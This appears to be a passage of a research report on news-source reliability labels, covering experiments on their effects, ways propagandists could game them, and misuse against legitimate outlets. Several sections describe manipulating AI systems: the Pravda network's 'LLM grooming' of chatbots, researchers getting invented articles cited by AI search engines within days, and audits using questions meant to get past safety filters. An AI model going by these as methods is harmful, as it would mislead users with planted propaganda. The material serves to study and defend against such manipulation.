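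The objection is about teaching, but it also applies to labels, because a reader who keeps seeing warnings may conclude that news in general is untrustworthy. *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* gives some support to the first step in this argument, citing evidence that media literacy increases scepticism towards news. Aslett and colleagues also note that some earlier interventions reduced belief in accurate as well as inaccurate information. One of these was a set of media literacy tips that Andrew Guess and colleagues tested in the United States and India. The tips lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but the drop was larger for false ones, so people became better at telling them apart.

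The experiments with source labels are more reassuring. In the NewsGuard trial, neither trust in the media nor belief in true statements fell. In the star-rating experiment, people remained about as willing to share true headlines. Unlike general warnings, labels can also show readers which sources deserve trust.

These results answer only part of boyd's objection. The trial lasted less than a month and found little effect of any kind, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of lessons or labels. boyd also worried that communities disagree about who has the authority to decide what is true. A person who rejects the rater may treat a low score as a recommendation, and an average across all participants could hide that reaction.

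### A bare score or a reason

An early study suggested that automated reliability estimates help readers more when they come with reasons. *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2019) asked 654 people to rate political articles from 1 (completely unreliable) to 10 (completely reliable). One group saw only the text, a second also saw an AI system's reliability estimate, and a third saw the estimate with the features behind it, such as emotional language, highlighted in the article.

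For unreliable articles, the average rating was 5.01 with the text alone, 4.79 with an unexplained estimate and 3.84 with an explained one. Only the explained estimate made a significant difference. For reliable articles, the unexplained estimate worked about as well as the explained one, raising the average from 6.64 to 7.34.

Some readers seemed to gain more than others. When shown the estimate without an explanation, people who read news several times a day raised their ratings of reliable articles from 6.7 to 7.6, while people who never read news lowered theirs from 6.4 to 5.6. The second change would mean that the people who most needed help judged reliable articles less accurately with the tool, but the difference between the groups' responses was not statistically significant. People who often shared news on social media judged unreliable articles much more accurately with the explanation,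 but still less accurately than people who never shared news.

Horne and colleagues used only articles that the AI system classified correctly, so they could not test whether an explanation helps people notice the system's mistakes. The highlighted features also kept readers' attention on the article, whereas lateral reading takes them away from the page.

There is good evidence that students can learn lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Sam Wineburg and colleagues studied 499 high school students in one American school district. Those whose teachers gave six lessons on the method became significantly better at judging online sources than students in comparable classes without the lessons. A label can support this habit if it leads to evidence the reader can check, but a bare score may encourage the reader to stop looking.

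In May 2026 NewsGuard extended its browser tool to show scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If an answer relies on the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, the user sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. NewsGuard says that users would otherwise have no way to recognise such sources, but its announcement includes no measurement of whether the scores improve users' judgment.

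*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 5,151 American AI users saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with icons identifying their sources, some with a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and some with neither. Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. The icons and confidence statements affected trust slightly, but only until people learned whether the answer was right. The icons carried no reliability scores, so NewsGuard's labels might do better.

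### Media background checks

A media background check describes an outlet in words instead of scoring it, so readers can decide which facts about its owner, funding or record matter for the story they are reading.

Schlichtkrull's software uses a language model to draft a summary of a news outlet from what the model learned in training. The software then runs seven Google searches about the outlet, and a second program extracts answers from up to 30 results for each search. The language model adds these findings to the draft one at a time.

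Eleven researchers in language technology tested the background checks by each answering ten questions using two web pages that disagreed, sometimes with the checks and sometimes without. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The checks did not make the questions themselves significantly easier to answer.

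This is evidence that the checks save effort, but not that they lead to better decisions, because Schlichtkrull did not report whether participants chose the right source more often. The participants were also experts, and when they had no background check, some searched the web for the same information, as a skilled lateral reader would. Ordinary readers are less likely to search, so they might gain more from the checks, but they might also be worse at noticing errors.

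The checks can also improve a chatbot's answers. The same participants compared answers GPT-4 wrote using a single web page with answers it wrote using both the page and a background check on the page's publisher. They preferred the answers written with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and those written without one in 26. They also rated the answers written with a check as less misleading.

The software's main weakness is that it leaves out most of the information in human-written reports. Schlichtkrull broke reports from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) into separate facts and checked the software's summaries against them. The best version reproduced 26.1% of the facts and contradicted 6.3%. The scoring is imperfect, since MBFC's own reports scored only 84.1% when he compared them with themselves, and a summary gets no credit for true facts that MBFC omitted.

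Newer models have barely improved on this. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a fixed collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets so that researchers can compare models on the same evidence. With access to these documents, eight models reproduced 24.6% to 29.9% of the facts in MBFC's reports. GPT-5-mini reproduced 27.8%, though it contradicted fewer facts than most of the others. The collection included the pages that MBFC's reports cite, so failure to find the right pages on the web cannot fully explain the low scores.

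Background checks on local newspapers scored poorly. Two of the researchers graded 108 checks from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written each one. For 71% of the local outlets, the checks scored 1 or less for useful information, and for 80% they scored 1 or less for how easily a reader could verify the claims.

For example, a model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a local paper, failing a fact-check. A reader could easily take this as praise, but it may only mean that no fact-checker has examined the paper. Like scores, written checks therefore help least with the small outlets that readers are least likely to know.

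### Schools, libraries and professional users

Labels have reached many classrooms and libraries without much evidence of what people learn from them. By the time the trial was reported in 2022, NewsGuard was free to students through the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin and to users of more than 750 libraries. Aslett and colleagues tested adults browsing on their own, so their results do not show what happens when a teacher discusses a label with a class. Wineburg's team tested lessons in lateral reading rather than NewsGuard's scores.

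A good classroom test of the labels would remove them at the end and ask students to judge unfamiliar sites. If they did no better than students who hadn't used the labels, the tool would not have taught them how to judge a site themselves. Teachers would also need to decide which signs of reliability are safe to teach, since propagandists can copy some of them.

Specialists tend to favour education over other remedies. In Heuer's survey of 34 misinformation experts, more than two thirds supported promoting media literacy, teaching in schools and universities, and helping people find information about claims and their sources. The survey collected expert opinion and did not test whether these measures work.

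Summaries of unfamiliar news outlets would probably save fact-checkers time. Nichols and colleagues cite an estimate that a journalist can take a full day to check a single claim, and a summary could shorten the search for evidence. But they tested the quality of the summaries and did not measure how much time working fact-checkers saved or whether they made fewer mistakes. They advise keeping human experts involved because the summaries can contain errors.

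Public bodies use source ratings too. During 2020, NewsGuard worked with the World Health Organization to report misinformation. In the first months of the pandemic, it flagged 371 websites for spreading false claims about Covid-19. Health officials can use a list like this to decide where to look, and may notice false rumours sooner. We can't tell from the number of flagged sites whether officials responded faster or whether fewer people believed the claims.

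## How propagandists and unreliable outlets can gain good labels

An unreliable outlet can earn a better label by becoming more reliable. It can also try to get one by copying the signs that raters and software treat as evidence of reliability. How often this works depends largely on how hard each sign is to copy.

### Which signs are easy to fake

Heuer and Glassman based their list of reliability criteria on sessions with 23 members of the state parliament of Bremen, in Germany, and 20 journalists from American news organisations. They treated the politicians as ordinary readers because none had expertise in producing news. Each participant explored three unreliable websites while thinking aloud, then rated each site's reliability and explained the rating.

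The participants used eleven criteria between them. Heuer and Glassman asked how the operator of an unreliable site might exploit each one. They then used signalling theory to separate the criteria that are hard to fake from those that are merely conventional. They judged six hard to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, sources and reputation. The table shows the five they judged easy to manipulate.

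| Criterion | Politicians who used it | Journalists who used it | How an unreliable site could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 87% | 20% | Refuse dubious ads, which costs little if a political backer pays the bills |
| Writing style | 78% | 55% | Tone down the wording and keep the false claims |
| Ownership | 57% | 50% | Name a misleading owner |
| Self-description | 52% | 75% | Write a reassuring "About us" page |
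| Design | 52% | 30% | Buy a professional template |

The politicians relied on most of these signs more than the journalists did, especially advertisements. But 90% of the journalists considered who had written the articles, compared with 39% of the politicians.

The paper is inconsistent about how easy ownership is to manipulate. The discussion lists it among the easy criteria, because a site can claim any owner and the participants rarely checked, but a summary table marks it as hard. Both classifications are defensible, since naming a false owner takes seconds but making the claim hold up against a search of company records or tax filings takes much more work. A rater who gives credit for disclosure, as NewsGuard does with 7.5 points for ownership and financing, therefore needs to check that the disclosure is true.

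Heuer and Glassman reached their classification by brainstorming, and they invite other researchers to test it. They showed participants only unreliable sites, so their study did not test how well the criteria would identify reliable ones.

### Whether language models make faking easier

Heuer and Glassman argue that social media has made it harder to invent authors, because readers can look up a reporter's connections and earlier work. Language models weaken this argument because they can quickly write a biography, past articles and months of social media posts for a reporter who doesn't exist. It is still hard to fake a work history that former colleagues would confirm, but few readers will call a reporter's last employer to check.

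Convincing sourcing has also become easier to produce. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to draft articles for an experiment on AI search engines, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Some of the articles were about concepts and products that did not exist. The researchers edited the drafts by hand and gave each at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, attributed quotations and links to other sources. They didn't test whether readers or professional raters would believe the articles, so the experiment shows only that it is easy to make an article look well sourced.

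How hard a sign of reliability is to fake depends on who or what checks it. An invented quotation won't fool a rater who contacts the person quoted, but it may well fool a program that only counts quotations. Software that compares an article's claims with outside evidence, like the system Eldifrawi and colleagues built, should be harder to fool than software that looks at style. But it still depends on web search results, which propagandists also try to influence.

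### How one link could change a label

Heuer and Glassman count reputation among the hard criteria because other people control it. The link rule that Burdisso and colleagues tested is an automated version of reputation, since it scores a site by the sites that link to it. The rule resists one obvious form of cheating but is very weak against another.

Suppose a propagandist sets up a hundred new websites, all of which link to an outlet that nobody has rated. The new sites have no ratings of their own and no links from rated sites, so each has a score of zero. However many of their links go to the outlet, each site contributes:

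0.4 × (share of links) × 0 = 0

The hundred sites add nothing to the outlet's score. Now suppose that one site with a score of 1, which human raters consider reliable, sends 1% of its links to the outlet. With γ again set at 0.4, the outlet gains:

0.4 × 0.01 × 1 = +0.004

The software labels any site with a score above zero "reliable", so this tiny gain is enough to get the label. The lower values of γ that worked best in the researchers' tests would shrink the gain, but the label would be the same.

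The calculation uses the share of a site's links that go to an outlet, so one link from a site with 100 links counts as much as 1,000 links from a site with 100,000. The easiest target for a propagandist would probably be a small, respectable site that accepts guest articles or has poor security.

The outlet could then pass its good label to the whole network. If it sent 1% of its links to each of the hundred new sites, each site would gain 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.000016. That is also above zero, so the software would label them all "reliable".

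This trick has limits. An equally strong link from a site with a score of −1 would cancel the gain. An outlet that human raters have already marked unreliable starts at −1, so it would need the equivalent of all the outgoing links of two and a half reliable sites just to reach zero. Unrated outlets have the most to gain, and they are the ones the software is meant to cover.

This attack is calculated from the published formula, and no one has observed it. But people do manipulate links for other reasons. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) describes search engine optimisation, the business of raising websites in search results, as an $80 billion industry. Some practitioners use networks of blogs, automated comments and link schemes, which are groups of sites that exist mainly to link to others.

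Link schemes already promote unreliable news. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) found that the schemes' links went disproportionately to unreliable news sites, although it had identified the schemes partly by their links to such sites. It also reports anecdotal evidence that some schemes are a paid service, which would explain why the same scheme promotes both scam casinos and unreliable news. The schemes are meant to improve search rankings, and neither paper reports a change in a reliability label. Most of them would probably not improve a site's label under the link rule anyway, because spam sites have no good score to pass on.

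Unreliable sites have had far fewer incoming links than real news outlets. *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (2021) gives a median of 307 linking domains for fake news sites and 41,300 for real ones. A method that compared the number and quality of links could use that gap, but a rule with a threshold of zero makes little use of it, since one good link may outweigh the absence of thousands.

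### China Daily's score

Some propaganda outlets are open about who controls them, so they can satisfy a rule about disclosing ownership. According to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026), the newspaper is a public institution directly under the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages it through the party's publicity department. In a US foreign-agent filing, *Supplemental Statement* (2026), its American distributor, China Daily Distribution Corp., names China Daily of Beijing as the foreign organisation it works for.

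In June 2026, the Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* criticised NewsGuard for giving China Daily 44.5 points out of 100 and the conservative American outlet Newsmax only 20. The Free Beacon, also a conservative site, has a NewsGuard score of 80 and disputes parts of NewsGuard's report on it. Brendan Carr had already made the complaint about Chinese state media in a 2024 letter to technology companies.

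NewsGuard's weights show that formal criteria explain only part of China Daily's score. The newspaper passed the 22-point criterion on false content, which gave it almost half of its points. The other 22.5 points can't include the 18 for gathering information responsibly, because no combination of the remaining criteria is worth 4.5. China Daily must therefore have failed that criterion and earned the 22.5 points on criteria with lower weights, such as those on headlines, corrections and disclosure.

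Newsmax failed the criterion on false content. If it had passed, it would have scored 42, still below China Daily's score. Newsmax's lower score therefore depends on the criteria that carry less weight as well as on NewsGuard's judgment about false stories.

NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that China Daily had not published false or egregiously misleading claims often enough to fail, while Newsmax had. He called the comparison cherry-picked, because conservative outlets such as Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily. In its report on China Daily, NewsGuard also acknowledges that the newspaper has denied considerable evidence of human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and warns that it "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy".

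Skibinski conceded a more serious weakness. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if there is clear evidence against it, and he accepted that China's control of information may prevent such evidence from coming out. He argued that guessing whether a claim is true would be worse. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, suggested not rating Chinese outlets at all. That would keep them from getting undeserved scores, but readers would also get no warning about them.

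This case shows how a government could raise its outlets' scores by suppressing evidence, without contacting the rater. Nobody has shown that China Daily or the Chinese government corrupted this label, and China Daily scores below 60, which NewsGuard calls unreliable.

A state newspaper can print thousands of accurate stories about trade and sport and distort only the few subjects its government cares about most. A program that judges outlets by their share of factual articles could give that newspaper a high rating. One of the journalists in Heuer and Glassman's study described a related technique, "framing by omission", in which each statement may be correct but the reader never gets the context.

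More broadly, the Free Beacon worried that AI models trained on NewsGuard's scores would learn to prefer Chinese state media to some American outlets. Skibinski said that AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American news sites.

### Front organisations and imitation sites

Other propagandists hide who they are. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights charity, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary force Wagner, founded it in 2021. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

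The British think tank Demos tested whether chatbots would recognise the foundation as a source of propaganda. The researchers took 50 propaganda claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked language models from five companies about these claims in English, French and German (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Euronews).

In 16.6% of the answers, the models treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested a retired model that only developers could use, and Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. The figures may therefore overstate the problem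 for ordinary users.

This case comes closest to a corrupted rating. The Demos researchers believe that some models treated the foundation as a genuine charity because its operators had surrounded its documents with misleading technical details. The models' answers implied a mistaken judgment about the source's reliability, but no rater published that judgment as a label.

A state-backed body posing as a fact-checker could do more direct damage, because raters such as MBFC rely heavily on other organisations' fact-checks. If a rater or a program accepted a sham fact-checker as independent, propaganda outlets could cite its verdicts as confirmation of their stories. Search-based software might then find two seemingly independent sources in agreement, although the same government controlled both. The Demos study shows that a front can pass as a neutral organisation, but not that a sham fact-checker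 has changed any outlet's label.

Imitation sites borrow the reputation of a real newspaper or of local newspapers in general. Euronews has reported on Russian propagandists who imitated local French media outlets and on others who published false claims under stolen bylines. A stolen byline passes a check that the author exists, because the journalist is real and has a good record.

Labels for whole domains offer some protection against fake copies of a real newspaper's website. NewsGuard attaches its score to a web address, so a copy at a slightly different address would not automatically get the original's score. A reader with the browser extension might notice the missing score, but many readers would not.

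Some automated methods may be easier to fool. A program that judges sites by their text could give a high rating to one that copies most of its articles from a real newspaper. A language model that rates outlets by name could confuse an imitation site with the original. The models that Yang and Menczer audited mixed up organisations even when nobody was trying to deceive them. The reports of imitation sites don't show that anyone has corrupted a label in these ways.

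### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publish in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network does no original reporting and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of its sites have addresses referring to regions of Ukraine, which could make them look like local news.

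The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. Researchers use the term *LLM grooming* for the tactic of putting so much material online that language models are trained on it or find it when they search the web.

NewsGuard tested the idea the following month by asking ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false stories in about 34% of answers, refuted them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

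Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the conclusion many people drew from these figures. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the sites to support a false claim.

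The researchers think *data voids*, subjects on which there is little reliable information, explain these results better than grooming does. Of the 34 references, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from the team's own questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Broad questions about well-known false claims produced none. When only Pravda has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches the web has little else to cite.

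Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's method, saying that the company did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's approach in an earlier audit shows how much the wording of questions can matter. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company tested each of 19 false stories with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request for disinformation. An average across all three is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate what an ordinary user would see.

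The newer study is limited too, because it used only 13 questions, all in English, on a single day in April 2025. Both explanations could be true, as an article by Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, points out. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have the most success on subjects that nobody else covers, so finding Pravda links only in answers to narrow questions doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. The evidence supports the view that Pravda material sometimes reaches users through gaps in coverage, but it is much weaker on whether the network has changed what models learn in training, because neither team examined the training data.

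Larger estimates often measure something broader than support for false claims. In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined Russian state media in chatbots' answers. The institute put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, and 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A chatbot may cite such a source to report what the Russian government claims, so this figure isn't comparable with the 5% of answers that supported false claims.

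Links to Pravda sites have also appeared in places that people and software tend to trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes citations of the network's domains in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X. In a web graph that included Wikipedia as a reliable site, such citations could raise a Pravda site's score in the way calculated above. However, the studies measured only citations and repeated claims, and none reports that a rater gave a Pravda site a good label.

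Labels can also help developers keep propaganda out of a language model's training data. TildeOpen's developers, for example, removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This works only for sites that somebody has already identified.

### Public posts in AI search

Liu and colleagues studied how easily an ordinary person can get a new article into the answers of AI search engines, which read web pages and cite them in a written reply. They collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search engines. Depending on the engine, the 20 most-cited domains received 21% to 71% of citations. Many of these domains were platforms where the public can publish. The researchers tested 22 such platforms and found that 15 had low or moderate barriers to opening an account and posting.

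They then published articles on some of the platforms and checked the search engines' answers for distinctive phrases from those articles. Within seven days, eight of the ten engines had cited their articles about an invented concept. Only three engines cited their posts about a subject that people had already discussed widely. In a separate test, the researchers paid a marketing company $14 to promote another invented topic, and one engine cited the resulting posts within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

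The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a frequently cited platform appeared in answers sooner than a matching article elsewhere, while dozens of posts on the researchers' own website received no citations in a week. This gives some support to Heuer and Glassman's view that reputation is hard to fake, because a new site could not easily build one. But an author on an open platform can benefit from the platform's reputation without having earned it, and would benefit in the same way from a single label for the whole domain.

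The experiment measured citations and did not test reliability labels. Its results might also apply to labels if the rating tool searches the web for information about an outlet, as Schlichtkrull's background checks do, or as a language model does when it looks up a site before rating it. A newly created outlet is a data void, since almost nobody has written about it. Its operators could publish their own accounts of its history, staff and awards on open platforms, and a tool that searches for the outlet's name might find little else.

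## How labels can be turned against legitimate outlets

Besides the accidental false flags that any tool produces, a legitimate outlet can get a bad label, or be harmed by one, in four ways. A dishonest person or a government may run the rating system. Someone may corrupt the data that rating software relies on, either the seed labels or the links between sites. Someone may apply honest labels only to chosen outlets, or change a cutoff or definition so that an outlet that used to pass now fails. Finally, an organised campaign may push an honest rater to change its rating.

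A label can do the same damage to an outlet whether it results from malice, a mistake or an honest disagreement about what counts as reliable. Each cause needs a different remedy, so evidence about motive matters.

### Anonymous and official raters

On November 24, 2016, *The Washington Post* reported the claims of PropOrNot, an anonymous group that had listed more than 200 websites as outlets for Russian propaganda. The Intercept (2016) pointed out that the list included WikiLeaks and the Drudge Report, left-wing sites such as Truthout and Black Agenda Report, and the libertarian site Antiwar.com. The article described many of the listed sites as critical of US foreign policy.

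PropOrNot said in its defence that it did not accuse every site on its list of working for Russia. A site qualified if it "wittingly or unwittingly" published or echoed Russian propaganda. But this test can't distinguish an agent from a writer who reached the same opinion independently. iMediaEthics' *Russian propaganda & fake election news story gets editor's note* reports that critics also complained that the group had listed some sites because of a single story.

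The group said it combined manual and automated analysis, and that its members stayed anonymous because they feared Russian hackers. The fear may have been genuine, but their anonymity meant nobody could check their expertise or interests. It is still unclear whether the bad entries came from malice or carelessness.

After what Columbia Journalism Review describes as two weeks of outcry, the *Post* added an editor's note saying that the newspaper did not vouch for PropOrNot's findings about any individual outlet, and that the group had since removed some sites from its list. Naked Capitalism (2016), a finance blog on the list, had asked for a retraction and called the note inadequate. The list also included RT, a Russian state broadcaster that does publish propaganda. RT used the note to dismiss the whole report as "sham research", and the list's carelessness made it easier for RT to pose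 as a victim.

A state can attach legal penalties to its labels. Since 2017, Russian law has allowed the government to designate media outlets as "foreign agents". In April 2021 the Justice Ministry added Meduza, an independent Russian-language news site based in Latvia, to its register. Meduza then had to print a prominent notice on its articles, and many advertisers soon left. Russian officials defend the register as disclosure of foreign funding and compare it with American law. The label does not measure accuracy, and officials did not need software to apply it. NewsGuard also includes disclosure among its criteria, but a government can use disclosure rules to punish outlets that criticise it.

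In April 2023, India's government tried to give itself the power to label individual reports. It changed its internet rules so that an official unit could mark online content about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left marked content up risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The government argued that the unit would deal only with false factual claims about the government's work and would leave opinion and satire alone.

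The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where a two-judge panel split in January 2024. On March 20 the government named the fact-checking arm of its Press Information Bureau as the official unit, and the Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. In September 2024 a third High Court judge found the rule unconstitutional, and the court struck it down.

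India's rule left officials to judge individual pieces of content. It did not use software or cover whole outlets, but it could still have affected source-reliability labels. Raters such as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) count failed fact-checks against an outlet. If a rater had accepted the unit's verdicts as independent, a newspaper's reliability score could have fallen each time it published something the government denied. This is a possible misuse rather than a documented one.

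### Corrupted seed labels

Someone who doesn't control a rater may still be able to change the data that software learns from. Burdisso and colleagues merged labels from MBFC, Wikipedia, NewsGuard and several lists of fake news sites. A false entry in any of these sources could affect how software labels outlets that none of them list.

Suppose a reliable site with a score of +1 sends 10% of its links to a local newspaper that nobody has rated and no other site links to. With γ at 0.4, the newspaper's score is 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = +0.04, so the link rule labels it reliable. If someone changes the reliable site's seed label to −1, the newspaper's score becomes −0.04 and its label changes to unreliable. The same happens to every other unrated outlet whose score depends only on that site. One altered entry could therefore change dozens of labels, and the owners of those outlets would have no reason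 to look for it.

A bad seed label can also spread through published research. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues list the 32 most-cited papers in their collection that mention MBFC, and eight of them develop methods for detecting misinformation. The team warns that other researchers or companies may adopt these models, and that users would struggle to trace a judgment back to MBFC. This concern applies to honest ratings as well as corrupted ones.

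Old copies of a label remain after the rater changes it. NewsGuard gave the *Daily Mail*'s website a poor rating in 2018 but raised it in January 2019 after discussions with the publisher. Burdisso and colleagues' 2024 paper still shows the old score of 15 out of 100, taken from a 2018 dataset, and their software placed the site almost at the bottom of its scale. Other raters also rated the *Mail* poorly, so an updated NewsGuard score might not have changed the result. But a publisher that wins an appeal against a rater cannot recall the old copies.

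### How links could drag down a local paper

An attacker could also leave the seed labels alone and use links. Take the same unrated newspaper, with its score of +0.04 from one reliable site. Two sites that human raters have already labelled unreliable now each send it 30% of their links. If both sites have a score of −1, they add:

2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × −1 = −0.24

The newspaper's score falls to 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20, and the software labels it unreliable. The newspaper did nothing to cause this, and its editor may not know the links exist. This is a calculation from the published formula, not an observed attack.

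The attack would take little effort. The newspaper's score is only 0.04 above the cutoff, so a single unreliable site could change the label by pointing slightly more than 10% of its links at the newspaper, or 11 links if it has 100. A new site would not work because its score is zero, but anyone who runs a known propaganda site could do it.

An unrated paper in the next town would also get a score below zero if its only incoming links came from this newspaper.

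Outlets that human raters consider reliable are much safer because they start at +1. Small outlets without a human rating, which automation is supposed to help, are the most exposed. They could lose their good label even without an attack, for example if a conspiracy site often cited a local paper's accurate crime reports.

*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* recommends not penalising a site for the links it receives, because its owner has little control over them. Following this principle would prevent the problem. The paper notes one exception to owners' lack of control, since Google lets them disavow unwanted links, but a local editor could do this only after discovering the links.

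The principle comes from work on search rankings that targeted link schemes rather than the sites that receive their links. Removing these schemes from a map of 93.9 million domains reduced the PageRank of unreliable news sites by 10% and that of reliable ones by 2%. This would not protect the newspaper in the example, because the researchers define a link scheme as a site that creates on the order of 100,000 links, and the attack needs only a few dozen.

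A developer could apply the principle by ignoring all links from unreliable sites. Burdisso and colleagues tested a rule that does this. An outlet's score rises when reliable sites link to it and falls when its own links lead to unreliable sites, directly or through other sites. Under this rule, the newspaper would keep its +0.04 as long as its own links did not lead to unreliable sites.

However, the rule was much worse at assigning labels than the rule that counts bad incoming links. On the largest test set, its average F1 score was 56.0, compared with 74.7 for the other rule. It ranked outlets about as well, with a correlation of 0.68 with NewsGuard's scores, compared with 0.67. The researchers explain that gains and losses under this rule are not on the same scale, so they don't balance at zero. The published test used zero as the cutoff, and a different cutoff might recover some of the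 lost accuracy.

The fairer rule could also penalize good journalism. Suppose the newspaper starts a fact-checking column, and 5% of its links now go to an unreliable site whose hoaxes it debunks. Those links lower its score by 0.05, from +0.04 to −0.01, which makes it "unreliable". The newspaper chose to add the links, but the rule counts a link that rebuts a story the same way as one that endorses it.

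### Moved cutoffs and changed definitions

Someone can also harm an outlet without changing any rating, by choosing the cutoff for a passing score. On Lin and colleagues' combined score, for example, a cutoff of 0.55 would fail Fox News (0.53) and pass MSNBC (0.59). An official who wanted that result could choose this cutoff and truthfully say that the scores came from experts.

Selective use of labels is harder to notice. Suppose a city government stops advertising in newspapers that score below 70 but checks only the scores of newspapers that have criticised the mayor. The policy punishes criticism even if every label is accurate. An outsider could discover this only by comparing the newspapers that lost advertising with those that had similar scores and kept it.

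Even a rater acting in good faith can produce a similar effect by widening the meaning of a label. The best-documented dispute of this kind is between the British opinion site UnHerd and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit founded in 2018. GDI has described its core output as the Dynamic Exclusion List, a list of publications at high risk of carrying disinformation. Advertising technology companies could license the list.

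UnHerd's chief executive, Freddie Sayers, investigated after the site earned, by his account, only 2% to 6% of the advertising revenue he expected. According to Press Gazette, a trade publication, the advertising company Teads eventually told him that Oracle's software was flagging UnHerd as disinformation based on GDI's data. Sayers (2024) describes an automatic process in which UnHerd's agency used an Oracle platform called Grapeshot to choose suitable websites, and Grapeshot took brand-safety data from GDI.

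In January 2024, after repeated requests, GDI replied that its team had reviewed the site again and would not change the rating because UnHerd continued to have "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives". It cited three articles. Kathleen Stock argued that it is a fiction that people can change sex, Julie Bindel called sex-change surgery "bodily mutilation", and Debbie Hayton, who is transgender, argued that women were losing ground to trans people.

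In the part of its reply that Sayers and Press Gazette quote, GDI does not identify a false statement in any of the three. Sayers says that GDI's website originally defined disinformation as "deliberately false content, designed to deceive", and that GDI later widened the term to cover "adversarial narratives", which may be factually accurate. Clare Melford, GDI's co-founder and chief executive, defended the wider definition in 2021, arguing that accurate content can still be extremely harmful.

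The stated rules of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) are narrower than this suggests. Its *Report September 2025* (2025) says that adversarial narratives are intended to mislead and to create long-term conflict, have a financial or geopolitical motive, and risk harming vulnerable people or institutions. It excludes matters on which "reasonable parties may disagree". GDI may have had other reasons for its decision, but those it gave UnHerd do not show that the articles met these conditions.

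GDI has a reasonable answer to the charge of censorship. Its chief executive writes in *Combating disinformation is not the same as censorship* (Melford, 2026) that GDI has no power to take down content and that advertisers have a right to choose where their ads appear. GDI also told a House of Lords committee that publishers have "no automatic right to expect advertisers' money", according to the law firm Wiggin.

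This answer defends an advertiser's right to avoid a divisive subject, but an advertiser would take the word "disinformation" to mean that the site misleads its readers. NewsGuard, which scores journalistic practices, gave UnHerd 92.5 out of 100 at the time. Both raters can be sincere because they measure different things. UnHerd's case is therefore better evidence of honest disagreement and a misleading label than of malice.

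An example from Melford's 2021 talk is closer to plain error. Melford cited a Spanish-language page as dangerous disinformation for saying that a third of British deaths from the Delta variant of Covid-19 were among vaccinated people. According to Sayers, official figures at the time showed that 12 of the 42 people who had died (29%) were fully vaccinated, so that statement was roughly right. But Melford had misread the headline. It said two thirds, which was wrong, so the page did deserve criticism, but for a different claim from the one Melford cited.

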